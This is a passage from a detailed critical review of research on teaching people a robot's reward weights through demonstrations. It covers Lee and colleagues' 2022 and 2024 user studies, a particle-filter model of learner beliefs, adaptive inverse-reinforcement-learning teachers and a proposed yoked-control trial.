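The worlds were disguised grids like those of 2021. A tiles world, with two kinds of tile that carried different penalties, replaced the two-goal world, which involved only one trade-off once the researchers had removed the option to exit. Participants watched five demonstrations in the delivery and tiles worlds and seven in the skateboard world, and unlike in 2021, they could replay earlier ones. The tests took the same form as in 2021.

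The analysis covers 212 people, because the researchers excluded four whose scores were far below the rest. The reported group sizes show that all four were in the group given expectation-based lessons. Excluding them favors that group, but four people out of 108 could change its average by only two or three points.

### The difficulty measure worked, the lessons less clearly

Participants answered 86% of easy tests correctly, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones, and their confidence fell as the tests got harder (rank correlation −0.36). Overlap is therefore a useful guide to difficulty, but the study does not show that it beats the older measure, which separated tests just as well in 2021 and had a slightly stronger link to confidence. The study also did not test the new measure's main attraction, that it can be tailored to one person, because every test was rated for the same imagined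 learner, who knew which features gained points and which lost them but nothing more precise.

Choosing demonstrations to contradict the learner's expectation made no significant overall difference to test scores (p = 0.49). It lowered scores on easy tests from 90% to 83% and raised them on hard tests from 37% to 44%. Each person took six tests at each level, so both changes amount to less than half a question per person. The loss on easy tests is clearly significant (p = 0.002), but the gain on hard tests is only marginally so (p = 0.048) and could disappear if the four excluded people were put back.

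People also rated the expectation-based lessons as more effortful, viewed each demonstration slightly more often (1.23 times on average, against 1.15) and spent about 18% longer on each test. They did not rate these lessons as significantly more informative.

Feature scaffolding had no significant effect on scores, effort or ratings when Lee and colleagues averaged over the two selection methods. The four groups taken separately look different. (The paper does not report the medium scores by group. The ones below follow from its other averages and may be off by two or three points.)

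| Lesson | Easy tests | Medium tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 91% | about 71% | 39% | 67% |
| 2021 method, features in stages | 88% | about 75% | 35% | 66% |
| Expectation-based | 75% | about 72% | 42% | 63% |
| Expectation-based, features in stages | 91% | about 68% | 45% | 68% |

The loss on easy tests came entirely from the group that saw expectation-based demonstrations with all the features introduced at once. This group scored 75%, significantly below each of the other three. People who saw expectation-based demonstrations with the features introduced in stages did as well on easy tests as any other group. Feature scaffolding therefore made a difference only when combined with the new way of choosing demonstrations, and averaging over both methods hid this effect.

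Lee and colleagues had expected the combined lesson to score highest overall. It did, but only by a point, and the differences among the four overall scores were not significant (p = 0.12). People also found it the hardest lesson, with a median effort rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 2 for each of the others.

### One world produced the pattern

When Lee reanalyzed the results by world for the thesis, the reversal was significant only in the skateboard world. There, people who saw expectation-based demonstrations answered 49% of hard tests correctly, compared with 27% for people taught with the 2021 method. On easy tests they did worse, with 59% correct compared with 77%. These gaps are about three times the averages over all three worlds, so the delivery and tiles worlds together contributed almost nothing to those averages.

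The skateboard world had the most finely balanced trade-offs. Fetching the skateboard, following the path and going straight to the goal could differ by only a fraction of a point. A method that concentrates on the learner's likely mistakes can therefore help more there than in a world where the penalties are round numbers. Narayan also found that scores depended on the world, both right after the lesson and later, so a result from one small grid does not reliably predict the result in another.

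The difference in effort was significant only in the tiles world, where the two methods produced similar scores. This makes it harder to argue that people did better on hard tests because the demonstrations made them think harder. Lee and colleagues suggest such a link, and compare it to Reiser's idea that support should sometimes challenge students, but they say the link was not statistically significant.

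### Why easy tests suffered

Lee and colleagues suspect that the first demonstrations were too far from what people expected. In the six-step algorithm, a learner who thinks that m is 10 may learn from a single video that it is at most 4. In *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) describes the aim as showing behavior that differs from the learner's expectation "just enough to be meaningfully informative", since someone may be unable to reconcile a large gap all at once.

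The four-group results fit this explanation. Introducing features in stages limits what each demonstration can reveal, which should make the steps smaller, and the loss on easy tests vanished when the program used stages. But this evidence is indirect, because the stages also changed which scenes people saw and how many weights each scene involved. The benefit might have come from dealing with two features at a time instead of from smaller surprises. The group that did badly also had its steps reduced to 70% of the maximum in two worlds, including the skateboard world, where the loss was concentrated. If step size was the problem, a 30% cut was not enough to solve it. The study did not compare steps of different sizes while keeping the features and their order the same, which would settle the question.

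The researchers suggest that feature scaffolding showed no average benefit because each world had only three features, which people may be able to track without help. Lee expects larger gains with more features, citing research which suggests that people struggle to reason about relationships among more than three variables. This is plausible but untested, and the method becomes computationally demanding at the point where scaffolding should start to help. The explanation also covers only the average result. In the expectation-based lessons, hiding one of only three features raised scores on the easy tests by 16 points.

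Lee and colleagues gave a third explanation in 2024. They describe the easy tests as covering ideas from early in the lesson and the hard tests as covering later ones, and suggest that the lesson moved past the early ideas too quickly, without checking that people had understood them. The 2022 study sorted its tests by overlap, not by which demonstration taught each point, so the link between easy tests and early ideas is an interpretation. None of the four groups had tests or corrections during the lesson, so the study does not show whether these would have helped, though three of the groups scored about 90% on easy tests without them.

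Lee also returns to an explanation offered for the 2021 results, that people were copying the demonstrations. A learner who knows the weights well enough to pass a hard test should also pass the easy ones, which demand less precision. In the skateboard world, the expectation-based group did nearly as well on hard tests as on easy ones. Copying could explain this, since someone who had just watched the robot go out of its way for a skateboard might fetch the skateboard in a layout where walking was better. But the 2021 method also ended with its most informative demonstrations, so copying alone does not explain why the two methods differed.

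## Tracking what the learner believes (2019–2024)

The 2022 program chose each demonstration by estimating what the learner expected, but it never checked that estimate. A program that adapts to a particular person has to check its estimates, because a demonstration that corrects one person's mistake may not correct another's.

Test answers can supply the evidence, but exact IRL cannot use an answer that contradicts the lesson. Suppose the robot takes a detour of two extra steps around one mud patch. An exact IRL learner concludes that the mud penalty m is at least 2. The person then sees a new layout, with two patches on the direct route and a detour of four extra steps, and traces a path straight through the mud. That path is best only if 2m is at most 4, so this person seems to believe that m is at most 2. Only m = 2 satisfies both constraints, and at that value the two routes are equally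 good. The region of possible beliefs has shrunk to a line with no area, so the program cannot sample from it.

The workshop paper *Closed-loop Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2023) gives this as one reason for giving up exact IRL as a model of the learner, along with the fact that people tend to reason approximately. A program could keep exact IRL by ignoring the learner's answer, but then the question would serve no purpose. It could instead drop an earlier constraint, but after several demonstrations it would need a way to tell which one the learner had missed.

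### Loops that taught software

Researchers first studied adaptive teaching of rewards with programs as the learners. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a learner that revises its reward weights after every demonstration:

λ_new = λ_old − η(μ_learner − μ_demonstration)

Here λ is the vector of the learner's current weights and η sets the size of each update. The two μ terms are the feature totals of the path the learner would have taken and the path it was shown. If the learner would have driven over grass and the demonstration avoids it, the weight on grass goes down.

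Their first teacher has access to this rule and the learner's current weights, so it can calculate where each possible demonstration would move the weights and show the one that brings them closest to the target. Kamalaruban and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, so halving the permitted error adds a roughly fixed number.

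A person's weights cannot be read in this way, so the second teacher works without knowing the update rule or seeing the learner's policy. It pauses every few demonstrations, gives the learner test drives, and uses them to estimate where the learner tends to go. It then shows the demonstration whose total reward differs most from what the learner would earn from the same starting point.

On a simulated road with 40 lanes, the learner began with some skill at avoiding cars and stones but still had to learn to keep off grass, avoid pedestrians and stay out of a restricted lane. The second teacher taught it much faster than random demonstrations did, and on the restricted lane this teacher even did better than the teacher with full knowledge. But after every five demonstrations, it gave the learner five test drives from each starting point. With one starting point per lane, that makes 200 test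 drives per round, too many for a human learner.

Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, removed the need to know how the learner learns. They score the difficulty of a demonstration as one divided by the probability that a given policy would produce its actions. The teacher shows the demonstration with the highest ratio of difficulty for the learner to difficulty for the teacher, which is the same as maximizing

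∏ π_teacher(a | s) / π_learner(a | s)

over the steps of the demonstration. Suppose the delivery robot crosses a patch of mud with probability 0.9 in each of two scenes. A learner gives this choice a probability of 0.1 in one scene and 0.5 in the other, and agrees with the robot about every other step. The ratios are 9 and 1.8, so the teacher shows the first scene. Like Lee and colleagues' 2022 method, this rule favors behavior that the learner does not expect. It also suits learners that copy actions without inferring a reward, which is useful because some people seem to learn that way.

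Yengera and colleagues assume that the teacher can see the learner's whole policy, though they suggest that in practice the teacher could estimate it by testing the learner. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, by Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2024), the teacher sees only the paths that the learner takes from starting states the teacher has chosen. The teacher must infer the learner's policy from those paths before it can pick a demonstration.

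| Teacher | What it knows about how the learner learns | What it sees of the learner's current state |
|---|---|---|
| Kamalaruban and colleagues, full knowledge | The exact update rule | The current weights and policy |
| Kamalaruban and colleagues, limited knowledge | Nothing | Test drives from every starting point, at intervals |
| Yengera and colleagues | Nothing | The whole current policy |
| Zayanov, Melo and Lopes | Nothing | Paths from starting states it chooses |

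A person learning about a robot might trace only a dozen routes in a lesson, so a teaching program that estimates what the person believes from those answers has to assume a lot about how people learn.

### How the particle filter works

Lee and colleagues estimate the learner's beliefs with a particle filter, a technique that robots often use to track their own position. The program maintains many guesses, called particles, each of which is one set of reward weights that the learner might believe in. As evidence arrives, the program adjusts how much each particle counts. As in the 2022 method, the possible beliefs form the surface of a sphere, and the particles start on the half where steps lose points.

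Each particle has a number that measures how plausible it is. The papers call it a weight, but this report calls it a share to avoid confusion with the reward weights. Whenever the learner watches a demonstration or gets a test wrong, the program updates the shares in three steps.

1. It turns the event into half-space constraints. For a demonstration, it compares the robot's route with the routes the learner might have expected, which can give several constraints. For a wrong answer, it compares the learner's route with the robot's, which gives one.
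2. It multiplies the share of each particle x by

   1 if μ·x ≥ 0, or e^(κ μ·x) if μ·x < 0

Here μ is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing into the side consistent with the event, and κ sets how sharply shares fall off on the other side.
3. It rescales the shares to add up to 1.

All particles on the consistent side keep their shares, because the evidence gives no reason to prefer one over another. On the inconsistent side, the multiplier falls off with distance from the boundary. The curve is part of a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. (As printed, the two parts of the formula in Lee and colleagues' 2024 paper differ by a factor of two at the boundary, although the text describes them as meeting there. The version above follows the text.)

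Lee set κ to 2 after trying different values. At that value, even a particle at the point farthest from the boundary keeps e^(−2), or about 14%, of its share, so no single event can rule out a belief. The filter would ignore the evidence if κ were 0 and would behave almost like exact IRL if κ were very large.

### Five particles, one demonstration and one wrong answer

Five particles are enough to show the arithmetic, though a real filter uses many more. Suppose each has a different mud penalty m, set at 0, 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps, and all give recharging no value and start with equal shares of the probability. In the order (mud, recharging, steps), the particle with penalty m is (−m, 0, −1) divided by √(m² + 1).

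The learner first watches the robot take a two-step detour around one patch, which implies that m is at least 2. The arrow μ is (−1, 0, 2)/√5, so

μ·x = (m − 2) / √(5(m² + 1))

For m = 1 this is −0.316, and the multiplier is e^(−0.632), or 0.53. For m = 0 the multiplier is 0.17. The other three particles are on the consistent side, so they keep their full shares until the rescaling.

In the next test, which has two patches and a four-step detour, the learner goes straight through. This answer implies that m is at most 2, so the weights of the particles at 3, 5 and 10 fall instead.

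| Mud penalty m | Share at the start | Multiplier for the demonstration | Share after it | Multiplier for the wrong answer | Share after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.17 | 5% | 1 | 7% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.53 | 14% | 1 | 21% |
| 3 | 20% | 1 | 27% | 0.75 | 30% |
| 5 | 20% | 1 | 27% | 0.59 | 23% |
| 10 | 20% | 1 | 27% | 0.49 | 19% |

Exact IRL would have deleted the particles at 0 and 1 after the demonstration and the other three after the wrong answer, leaving none. The filter keeps all five and represents the learner's belief as a mixture, which is sensible for someone whose answer conflicts with the demonstration they watched.

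However, the filter changes little after a wrong answer. The combined share of the particles that put m above 2 rose from 60% to 81% after the demonstration and fell only to 72% after the learner contradicted it. The share at 3, the robot's true penalty, went up because 5 and 10 are farther from the boundary and lost more. If the learner kept making the same mistake and saw no more demonstrations, most of the share would move below 2 only after four wrong answers in a row. These figures depend on where the five particles start, but they show how gradual the update is at κ = 2. The teaching loop does not rely on this update to identify the constraint the learner missed, since it works that out directly from the wrong answer.

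### Resampling and resetting

After many updates, a few particles may hold nearly all the share, and the rest are wasted on beliefs the learner almost certainly doesn't hold. The program measures this with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. In the example it is 5 at the start, 4.1 after the demonstration and 4.4 after the wrong answer, which made the shares more even again. When the effective sample size falls below a threshold, the program draws a new cloud, choosing particles in proportion to their shares.

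The method also adjusts the number of particles to keep the estimated approximation error within a set limit. It adds a little random noise to each new particle, because exact copies could not shift if the learner's beliefs turned out to be elsewhere. The resampling threshold serves the same purpose, since resampling too often would bunch the particles together. Lee and colleagues contrast their method with a 2019 one by Sandy Huang and colleagues, which modeled the learner with a fixed list of candidate rewards and only changed their probabilities. If none of the original candidates is close to the truth, the 2019 method cannot add a better one.

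Resampling does not help when all the particles are in the wrong place. Suppose the filter has settled on three particles, at m = 2.5, 3 and 3.5, each with a third of the share. The learner then predicts that the robot will walk two extra steps to cross a patch of mud, as if mud earned points. All three particles are far on the wrong side of this constraint, and their multipliers are 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26. After rescaling, the shares are 31%, 33% and 36%. The learner has revealed a serious misunderstanding, but the estimate has hardly moved, and it has moved in the wrong direction, toward a higher mud penalty.

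The program detects this case by checking the total share before rescaling, which fell to 24% here, compared with 69% after the wrong answer in the earlier example. When the total falls below a threshold, the program resets the filter by adding new particles, drawn mostly from the side that fits the learner's answer. The idea comes from robot navigation, where a robot that has been picked up and moved has to give up its old estimate of where it is. Researchers call this the kidnapped robot problem.

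### Choosing beliefs to plan for

The program uses the cloud to work out what the learner might expect the robot to do in each new scene. Finding the best route for every particle would take too long during a lesson, so it picks 25. It first makes a copy of the cloud in which particles with larger shares appear more often. Then it repeatedly picks the particle farthest from those already picked, since neighboring particles usually predict the same route. With this rule, the largest distance from any particle in the copy to its nearest pick is never more than twice the smallest that any choice of 25 could achieve.

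As in 2022, spread-out picks can still miss a belief that matters, because beliefs that are close together on the sphere may predict different routes. If the program picked only three of the five particles in the example, starting with m = 3, it would next pick 0 and then 1. It would skip 5 and 10 because both lie within 13 degrees of 3, while 0 is 72 degrees away. All three picks predict that the robot will cross a patch of mud to avoid a four-step detour, but 5 and 10 predict that it will go around. The program would treat the scene as unable to surprise the learner, even though the scene would contradict the predictions of 5 and 10, which have a 42% share after the wrong answer. Picking 25 particles makes gaps like this much less likely.

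To avoid delays during the lesson, Lee also computed the robot's best behavior in advance for 2,500 sets of weights spread over the sphere, and matched each particle to the nearest set. If the sets are evenly spaced, a particle at m = 3 could be treated as having any m from about 2.6 to 3.5. That probably made little difference in the delivery world, which had only ten squares, but a larger world with finer trade-offs would need more sets.

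According to the workshop paper, the program still selects its initial demonstrations as if the learner used exact IRL, and uses the filter only to guide the corrections that follow. In that respect, using the filter is more like repairing a fixed curriculum than writing a new one for each learner.

### What the filter takes for granted

The program updates the filter when it shows a demonstration, whether or not the learner has understood it. The gentle value of κ allows for some misunderstanding, but by the same amount for every learner and scene, so the update is the same for someone who looked away from the screen as for someone who worked out the exact trade-off. Showing the same demonstration twice also moves the shares twice, which may be right for someone who missed the point the first time but overstates what anyone else gained.

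The filter also uses the same κ for demonstrations and wrong answers, although a demonstration indicates what the learner should believe and an answer indicates what they do believe. Since a demonstration can produce several constraints and a wrong answer only one, a demonstration can affect the filter's estimate more. Using a higher κ for answers would be a simple change and would make the filter respond faster in cases like the five-particle example.

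That change would carry a risk, because the filter treats every wrong answer as a sign of a mistaken belief about the weights. People who know the weights can still misjudge a route, as Sukkerd and colleagues' participants did. Someone who knows that m is 3 but miscounts the squares in a detour will give the same answer as someone who thinks m is 1.5. A higher κ would make the program more likely to reteach the person who miscounted a lesson they already understand. Testing the same constraint again before updating would help to distinguish a miscount from a mistaken belief, but it would lengthen the lesson.

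Every particle is a set of weights on the same few features, so the filter cannot represent a learner who has the wrong features in mind. If a newcomer thinks that the robot avoids plants, for example, the filter can only fit the resulting mistakes with odd beliefs about mud. The researchers made this less likely by telling participants the features. Lee writes that the methods were designed for rewards that divide cleanly into separate, meaningful features, and suggests that inferring a reward depends on how well the learner can model those features.

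Kamalaruban and colleagues' experiments show how badly an adaptive teacher can do when this assumption fails. In one version, driving in the restricted lane earned one point, or lost five if police were present. Their learner added up a separate value for each feature, so it could not represent a rule that combined two. Its largest errors were in that lane, so the limited-knowledge teacher kept choosing it, although the learner made no progress. Overall, the learner did worse than with random demonstrations. A learner that could represent the combination did not have this problem. A human learner with a missing concept could keep a teaching program stuck on one topic in much the same way, since targeting the biggest error helps only if the next example can reduce it.

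The update rule also has no term for forgetting. The shares change only when the learner watches a demonstration or answers a test, so a constraint taught in the first minute of the lesson still counts in full at the end. A later mistake can correct the estimate, but only if a test covers the forgotten point. This may not matter much in a 20-minute lesson, but it would for a worker who took the lesson on Monday and returned to the robot the following week, since Roediger and Karpicke's students had forgotten much of a passage after seven days.

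### Did the estimate match what people believed?

Checking the filter's accuracy directly would be fairly easy. Before each test, the program could calculate the share of particles that predict each possible route, and the researchers could compare these forecasts with the routes people traced. If 80% of the particles predict the robot's true route, about 80% of people should get the test right. Neither the 2024 paper nor the thesis chapter on the filter reports such a comparison. The 2024 trial does not settle whether the filter is accurate either, because it compared whole teaching methods and did not test the loop without the filter.

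The closest available evidence comes from a question Lee asked after the tests in each world, when participants gave their best guess at the reward weights. Lee scored only the signs, meaning whether each feature gained or lost points. In the delivery world, 111 of the 202 people with recorded answers were correct (55%), and in the skateboard world 107 of 200 were (about 54%). Each person's answer has a single verdict, so one wrong sign presumably made the whole answer incorrect.

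Among people who had the full loop, 28 of 68 got the signs wrong in the delivery world. The loop moved on only when they had answered its tests correctly, and nearly every demonstration would have pushed the particles toward the right signs. The filter had therefore probably settled on beliefs that many of these people could not state. They may have learned to predict the robot without being able to put numbers on its priorities. If so, the filter could still forecast their routes well. Lee takes the result as a further sign that people do not work through IRL in the way the model assumes, and suggests that the harder skateboard world may have led them to imitate instead. A learner who imitates has no reward weights for the particles to track, so tracking that learner would need a different kind of model.

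## Teaching with tests and feedback: the loop and its trial (2024)

Lee and colleagues use their estimate of what a learner believes in a loop that shows a few demonstrations, tests the learner on them and reteaches whatever the learner got wrong. In their 2024 trial, people who went through the loop lost 43% less reward on their predictions than people who only watched demonstrations. The researchers credit lessons tailored to each learner, but the loop also made people practice, and the trial cannot separate the two effects.

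### One lesson, step by step

The program sorts the constraints that the robot's behavior can reveal into batches of related knowledge components, and each batch becomes a lesson. In the delivery world, the lessons follow the three stages of the 2022 curriculum, starting with the mud penalty m. The mud lesson might run like this:

1. The robot demonstrates one new constraint at a time, here the two limits from the mud example, m ≥ 2 and then m ≤ 4.
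2. The learner takes diagnostic tests, tracing the robot's route in new layouts. The program picks layouts that look unlike the demonstrations and contain distracting clutter, so remembering a picture is little help.
3. Suppose the learner sends the robot through a patch that it would have avoided by taking two extra steps. The program shows the learner's route next to the robot's.
4. The program compares the two routes to find the constraint the learner missed, here m ≥ 2, and demonstrates it again in the plainest scene it can find.
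5. The learner takes a remedial test of that constraint, again in a cluttered layout.
6. If this answer is also wrong, the demonstrations stop. The program gives new tests, with feedback on each mistake, until the learner gets one right.

The next lesson then begins. A learner who passes all the diagnostic tests goes straight to it.

The targeted constraint can change during the loop. After being corrected in step 3, the learner might overcompensate in step 5 and send the robot on a four-step detour around a single patch. That route breaks the upper limit, m ≤ 4, so the next test is about the upper limit. The missed constraint can even be one that the lesson did not cover. The particle filter helps to choose the remedial scenes, but step 3 doesn't involve guessing the foil, because the learner has just drawn it.

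Step 6 is harder to justify. Before the trial, Lee defended it in *Making Robot Policies Transparent to Humans Through Demonstrations* by citing the testing effect. But that effect depends on the learner having something to recall, and someone who fails two tests in a row may never have understood the constraint. The feedback still shows this person the robot's route, but in cluttered scenes, and the 2021 experiments suggest clutter makes trade-offs harder to learn.

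One right answer is also weak evidence of mastery, since someone guessing between two sensible routes has an even chance of passing. The tests may have been too hard. Lee mentions the language app Duolingo, which aims for questions that a user has an 81% chance of getting right. The loop has no such target, and only one of the 70 people who took it in the trial got through both worlds without failing a diagnostic test.

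### What the trial compared

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person learned about the robot in two disguised grid worlds, in varying order. The delivery world had ten squares and the skateboard world had 24. In the skateboard world, the agent lost one point per step but got back 0.825 for each step on the skateboard and 0.4875 for each step on a marked path. As in earlier studies, participants had to infer only the weights. Right after the teaching in each world, they predicted the robot's route in six new layouts of varying difficulty.

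Each participant had one of three kinds of teaching:

- Fixed demonstrations, which the researchers chose in advance using the 2022 method.
- Tests and feedback. These participants took a diagnostic test after each lesson and saw the robot's route if they got it wrong, but had no remedial demonstrations or tests.
- The full loop.

The full loop has no set length, so the researchers ran that group first. Its median participant had 11 interactions in the delivery world and 22 in the skateboard world, counting each demonstration and each test as one. The researchers then gave the other two groups the same number of interactions in each world. As a result, participants did not have an equal chance of being placed in each of the three groups, and those who signed up later may have differed from those who signed up first.

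The researchers excluded two people, both from the full-loop group, which left 68 in each group. One had never failed a diagnostic test and so had seen no remedial teaching. The other had repeatedly failed similar tests and gone through far more interactions than the rest of the group. The researchers took this as a sign of inattention, but the person may have been stuck in step 6, which has no exit for someone who keeps failing. The two exclusions should roughly balance out in the average, since the first person probably scored high and the second probably scored low.

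### The 43% and what lies behind it

The table shows average regret, so lower numbers are better.

| Teaching | Delivery world | Skateboard world | Both worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed demonstrations | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Tests and feedback | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Full loop | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The 43% drop, from 0.42 with fixed demonstrations to 0.24 with the full loop, was the only significant difference between groups over both worlds (p = 0.027). The group with tests and feedback did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the gain came from the skateboard world, where the full loop was significantly better than fixed demonstrations (p = 0.014). In the delivery world, the full loop did no better than tests and feedback.

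These losses are easier to judge in steps. Because the researchers scaled each world's weights to a length of 1, each step in the delivery world lowers the reward by about 0.21. People who watched fixed demonstrations lost about one step's worth of reward per test, and people in the full loop lost about three-quarters of a step. In the skateboard world, each step on foot lowers the reward by about 0.72, and the average loss was 0.86 of a step with fixed demonstrations and 0.45 of a step in the full loop.

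Measured this way, the gain in the skateboard world is less than twice the gain in the delivery world, but in raw regret it is about six times as large. Averaging raw regret over both worlds therefore gives the skateboard world more weight. Lee also divided regret by the reward of the best route to remove the difference in scale, and the same findings stayed significant. The loop probably helps more in the harder world, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

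The choice of measure matters more. Lee reports that the researchers found no significant results when they scored each answer as right or wrong, so they used regret as a finer measure. Choosing regret after seeing those results makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Doubling the p-value to allow for two analyses would give 0.054, though this correction is strict because the two measures overlap. The trial therefore gives no firm evidence that the loop helped people predict the robot's exact route more often. It may mostly have reduced the regret of their wrong answers.

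The published scores also average over easy, medium and hard tests. The researchers built the loop partly because the 2022 lessons had lowered people's scores on easy tests, and these averages cannot show whether the loop solved that problem.

### The lessons that felt better

The three groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the robot (p = 0.41). In the skateboard world, people who had watched fixed demonstrations made the largest errors but rated their understanding highest, at an average of 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the full loop and 3.1 for tests and feedback.

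Participants also rated how frustrating, confusing and taxing the lessons were, and the researchers combined these ratings into a usability score. In the skateboard world, tests and feedback scored 2.6 and fixed demonstrations 3.2, a significant difference (p = 0.006). Several people who had tests and feedback wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues suggest that people get frustrated when they learn they are wrong and then get no further teaching.

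The full loop provides that teaching, but people did not find it significantly more usable than fixed demonstrations in either world. Lee writes in a thesis summary that they did in one world, but the detailed results do not support this. One participant in the full loop wrote, "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong."

### Did tailoring cause the gain?

Lee and colleagues argue that the full loop's advantage over fixed demonstrations shows the importance of tailoring because the groups had the same median number of interactions, but some interactions teach more than others. A test with feedback counts as one interaction, though the learner studies a new scene, commits to a prediction and then sees the robot's route. The fixed lessons had 11 and 22 demonstrations, compared with five and seven in the same two worlds in 2022, so many of them probably repeated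 what people had already seen. Groups with the same median can also differ in their total number of interactions. In the full loop, a learner who kept failing received more teaching, while a struggling learner in the fixed group received the same amount as everyone else.

The group with tests and feedback is the best available check, because it had practice without remedial teaching. Its regret was about three-quarters of the way from the fixed group's to the full loop's. The remaining gap, 0.04 before rounding, is the trial's estimate of what remedial teaching added, though part of it may come from the extra practice in the remedial tests. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.17 for this gap, so remedial teaching could have done slight harm or been worth as much as the whole 43%.

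The benefit of tests and feedback alone is just as uncertain, with an interval from about zero to 0.26. Narayan cites the trial as showing that feedback on tests improves people's predictions, a stronger claim than the trial can support.

The loop tailors its lessons to what people believe about the weights, so if tailoring caused the gain, the full-loop group should have understood the weights better than the group that watched fixed demonstrations. But in the skateboard world, where regret fell by nearly half, 54% of the full-loop group and 55% of the fixed-demonstration group knew which features gained points and which lost them. In the delivery world, the figures were 59% and 52%, a difference of about five people.

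A follow-up experiment in Lee's thesis points the same way. One group of 68 people had no lessons at all. They saw the exact weights as a bar chart and as numbers, which stayed on the screen during the tests. A second group had the full loop, and a third had both. Average regret was 0.66 with the stated weights, 0.24 with the loop and 0.22 with both, and the last two did not differ significantly. In the skateboard world, the figures were 1.07, 0.33 and 0.32. (The full-loop scores are the same as in the first trial, so the follow-up seems to have reused that group.)

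People who were shown the exact weights did worst, even though they had no wrong beliefs about the weights for a teacher to correct. They had not watched the robot or predicted any of its routes in these worlds before the tests. The loop must therefore have taught people something besides the weights, most likely how to find the best route in a layout. People could learn that by watching and practicing, whether or not the program chose the scenes to suit them. The follow-up can't separate the effect of practice from that of demonstrations, because the group given the weights had neither. Across the two studies, people who only watched demonstrations in the skateboard world had a regret of 0.62, compared with 1.07 for those who only saw the weights.

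This result is also relevant to whether to state a robot's reward or show its behavior. Sanneman and Shah had found that stating the weights worked best in their two tasks, where the demonstrations showed moments at which the robot's best and worst actions differed most in value. Lee suggests that the best method depends on the task, and that stating the weights becomes less adequate as tasks get more complex. In AIhub's *Interview with Mike Lee* (2024), Lee adds that the weights may be enough in easier worlds, where demonstrations help less and may not justify the extra effort. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2025) return to the two forms of teaching in *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication*.

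The group with stated weights also overestimated its understanding the most, rating it 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for the full-loop group. Without a test, these people would have had little reason to think they needed more teaching.

There is still a reasonable case for tailoring. The three groups in the first trial finished in the order the researchers had predicted. In the skateboard world, the full loop's advantage over tests and feedback alone was 0.08, twice the average gap. Some people who failed a test asked for more demonstrations, which the full loop provides. The trial is too small to confirm or rule out a benefit of this size.

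### A trial that could separate tailoring from practice

The trial needed what psychologists call a yoked control, a group that practiced as much as the full-loop group but on lessons tailored to someone else. Each person in this group would be paired with someone who had already completed the full loop, and would go through that partner's exact sequence of demonstrations and tests. They would trace their own routes and get feedback on their own answers. Both partners would see the same scenes in the same order, but only the full-loop partner would get them in response to their own mistakes.

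The full loop also decides when to stop teaching a learner, which may matter as much as the choice of scenes. Another group could therefore continue until they succeeded, as in the full loop, but the program picked their remedial scenes at random from the same lesson.

| Group | Practice with feedback | What decides the amount | What decides the remedial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | Yes | The learner's own answers | The learner's own mistakes |
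| Partner's sequence | Yes | The partner's answers | The partner's mistakes |
| Random scenes | Yes | The learner's own answers | Chance |
| Fixed demonstrations | No | Set in advance | No remedial scenes |

If the full loop did better than the partner's sequence, tailoring helped. If the loop also did better than random scenes, choosing scenes to match the learner's mistakes was part of the reason. If the partner's sequence did as well as the full loop and both did better than fixed demonstrations, practice alone could explain the 2024 result.

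The researchers would need recorded sequences before they could start the yoked group. They could collect a few dozen and then randomly assign every later participant to one of the four groups, which would avoid the 2024 trial's problem of running one group first. They would also have to hide the source of the sequence, because a message such as "let's go over that again" would confuse someone who had just answered correctly.

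Given how much scores varied in 2024, the trial would need about 950 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in regret. Tailoring may also make little difference in worlds this small, because people tend to make the same mistakes. Narayan found that on some tests in the earlier research, a single wrong route accounted for most of the errors. A remedial lesson built for one learner would then suit many others. Before running the trial, the researchers could check how often two people's sequences differed, and choose a world in which they often did.

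A second test a day or a week later would also help, because the benefits of practice may not appear in the first few minutes. Narayan's thesis reused the 2024 lessons in a fixed form, with the same kind of tests and feedback, and tested people again after 24 to 36 hours. In the group that only predicted routes, 12 of 14 people returned, and on average they got fewer answers right than the first time. The drop did not differ significantly from the changes in the other groups, and may be due to chance with so few people. Some of the delayed tests should also use layouts much larger than ten or 24 squares, where remembering the lesson's scenes would help little.

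## Letting learners choose, and teaching groups (2022–2025)

In the 2024 trial, the program chose every demonstration and test and taught one person at a time. But learners may know better than a program what confuses them, and several people often work around the same robot. Researchers have tried letting learners choose some examples and teaching a whole team with one set of demonstrations.

### Examples on request

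Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, let people set up a scene on a screen and ask what the robot would do in it. Their program, AI Teacher, could also choose examples itself. It kept a list of rewards the learner might have in mind, made by shuffling the true weights among the features. It searched several examples ahead for the sequence that would best guide the learner to the right reward, whereas Lee and colleagues' 2022 program looked only one demonstration ahead.

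The researchers recruited 24 people at Rice University to learn about three simulated robots:

- A rescue robot put out a fire, cleared debris, picked up a patient and visited a hospital, in that order, and kept out of a pond.
- A navigation robot went to the nearest odd-numbered door and avoided even-numbered doors and patches on the floor.
- A recycling robot picked items off a moving conveyor belt, with about 80,000 possible states.

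Each participant had 25 examples per robot. For one robot, a program chose all the examples. For another, the participant requested them all, and for the third, the participant decided how many of the 25 to request and how many to let the program choose. The researchers varied which method went with which robot. Participants then answered 20 multiple-choice questions about the robot's next action and ranked its goals by priority.

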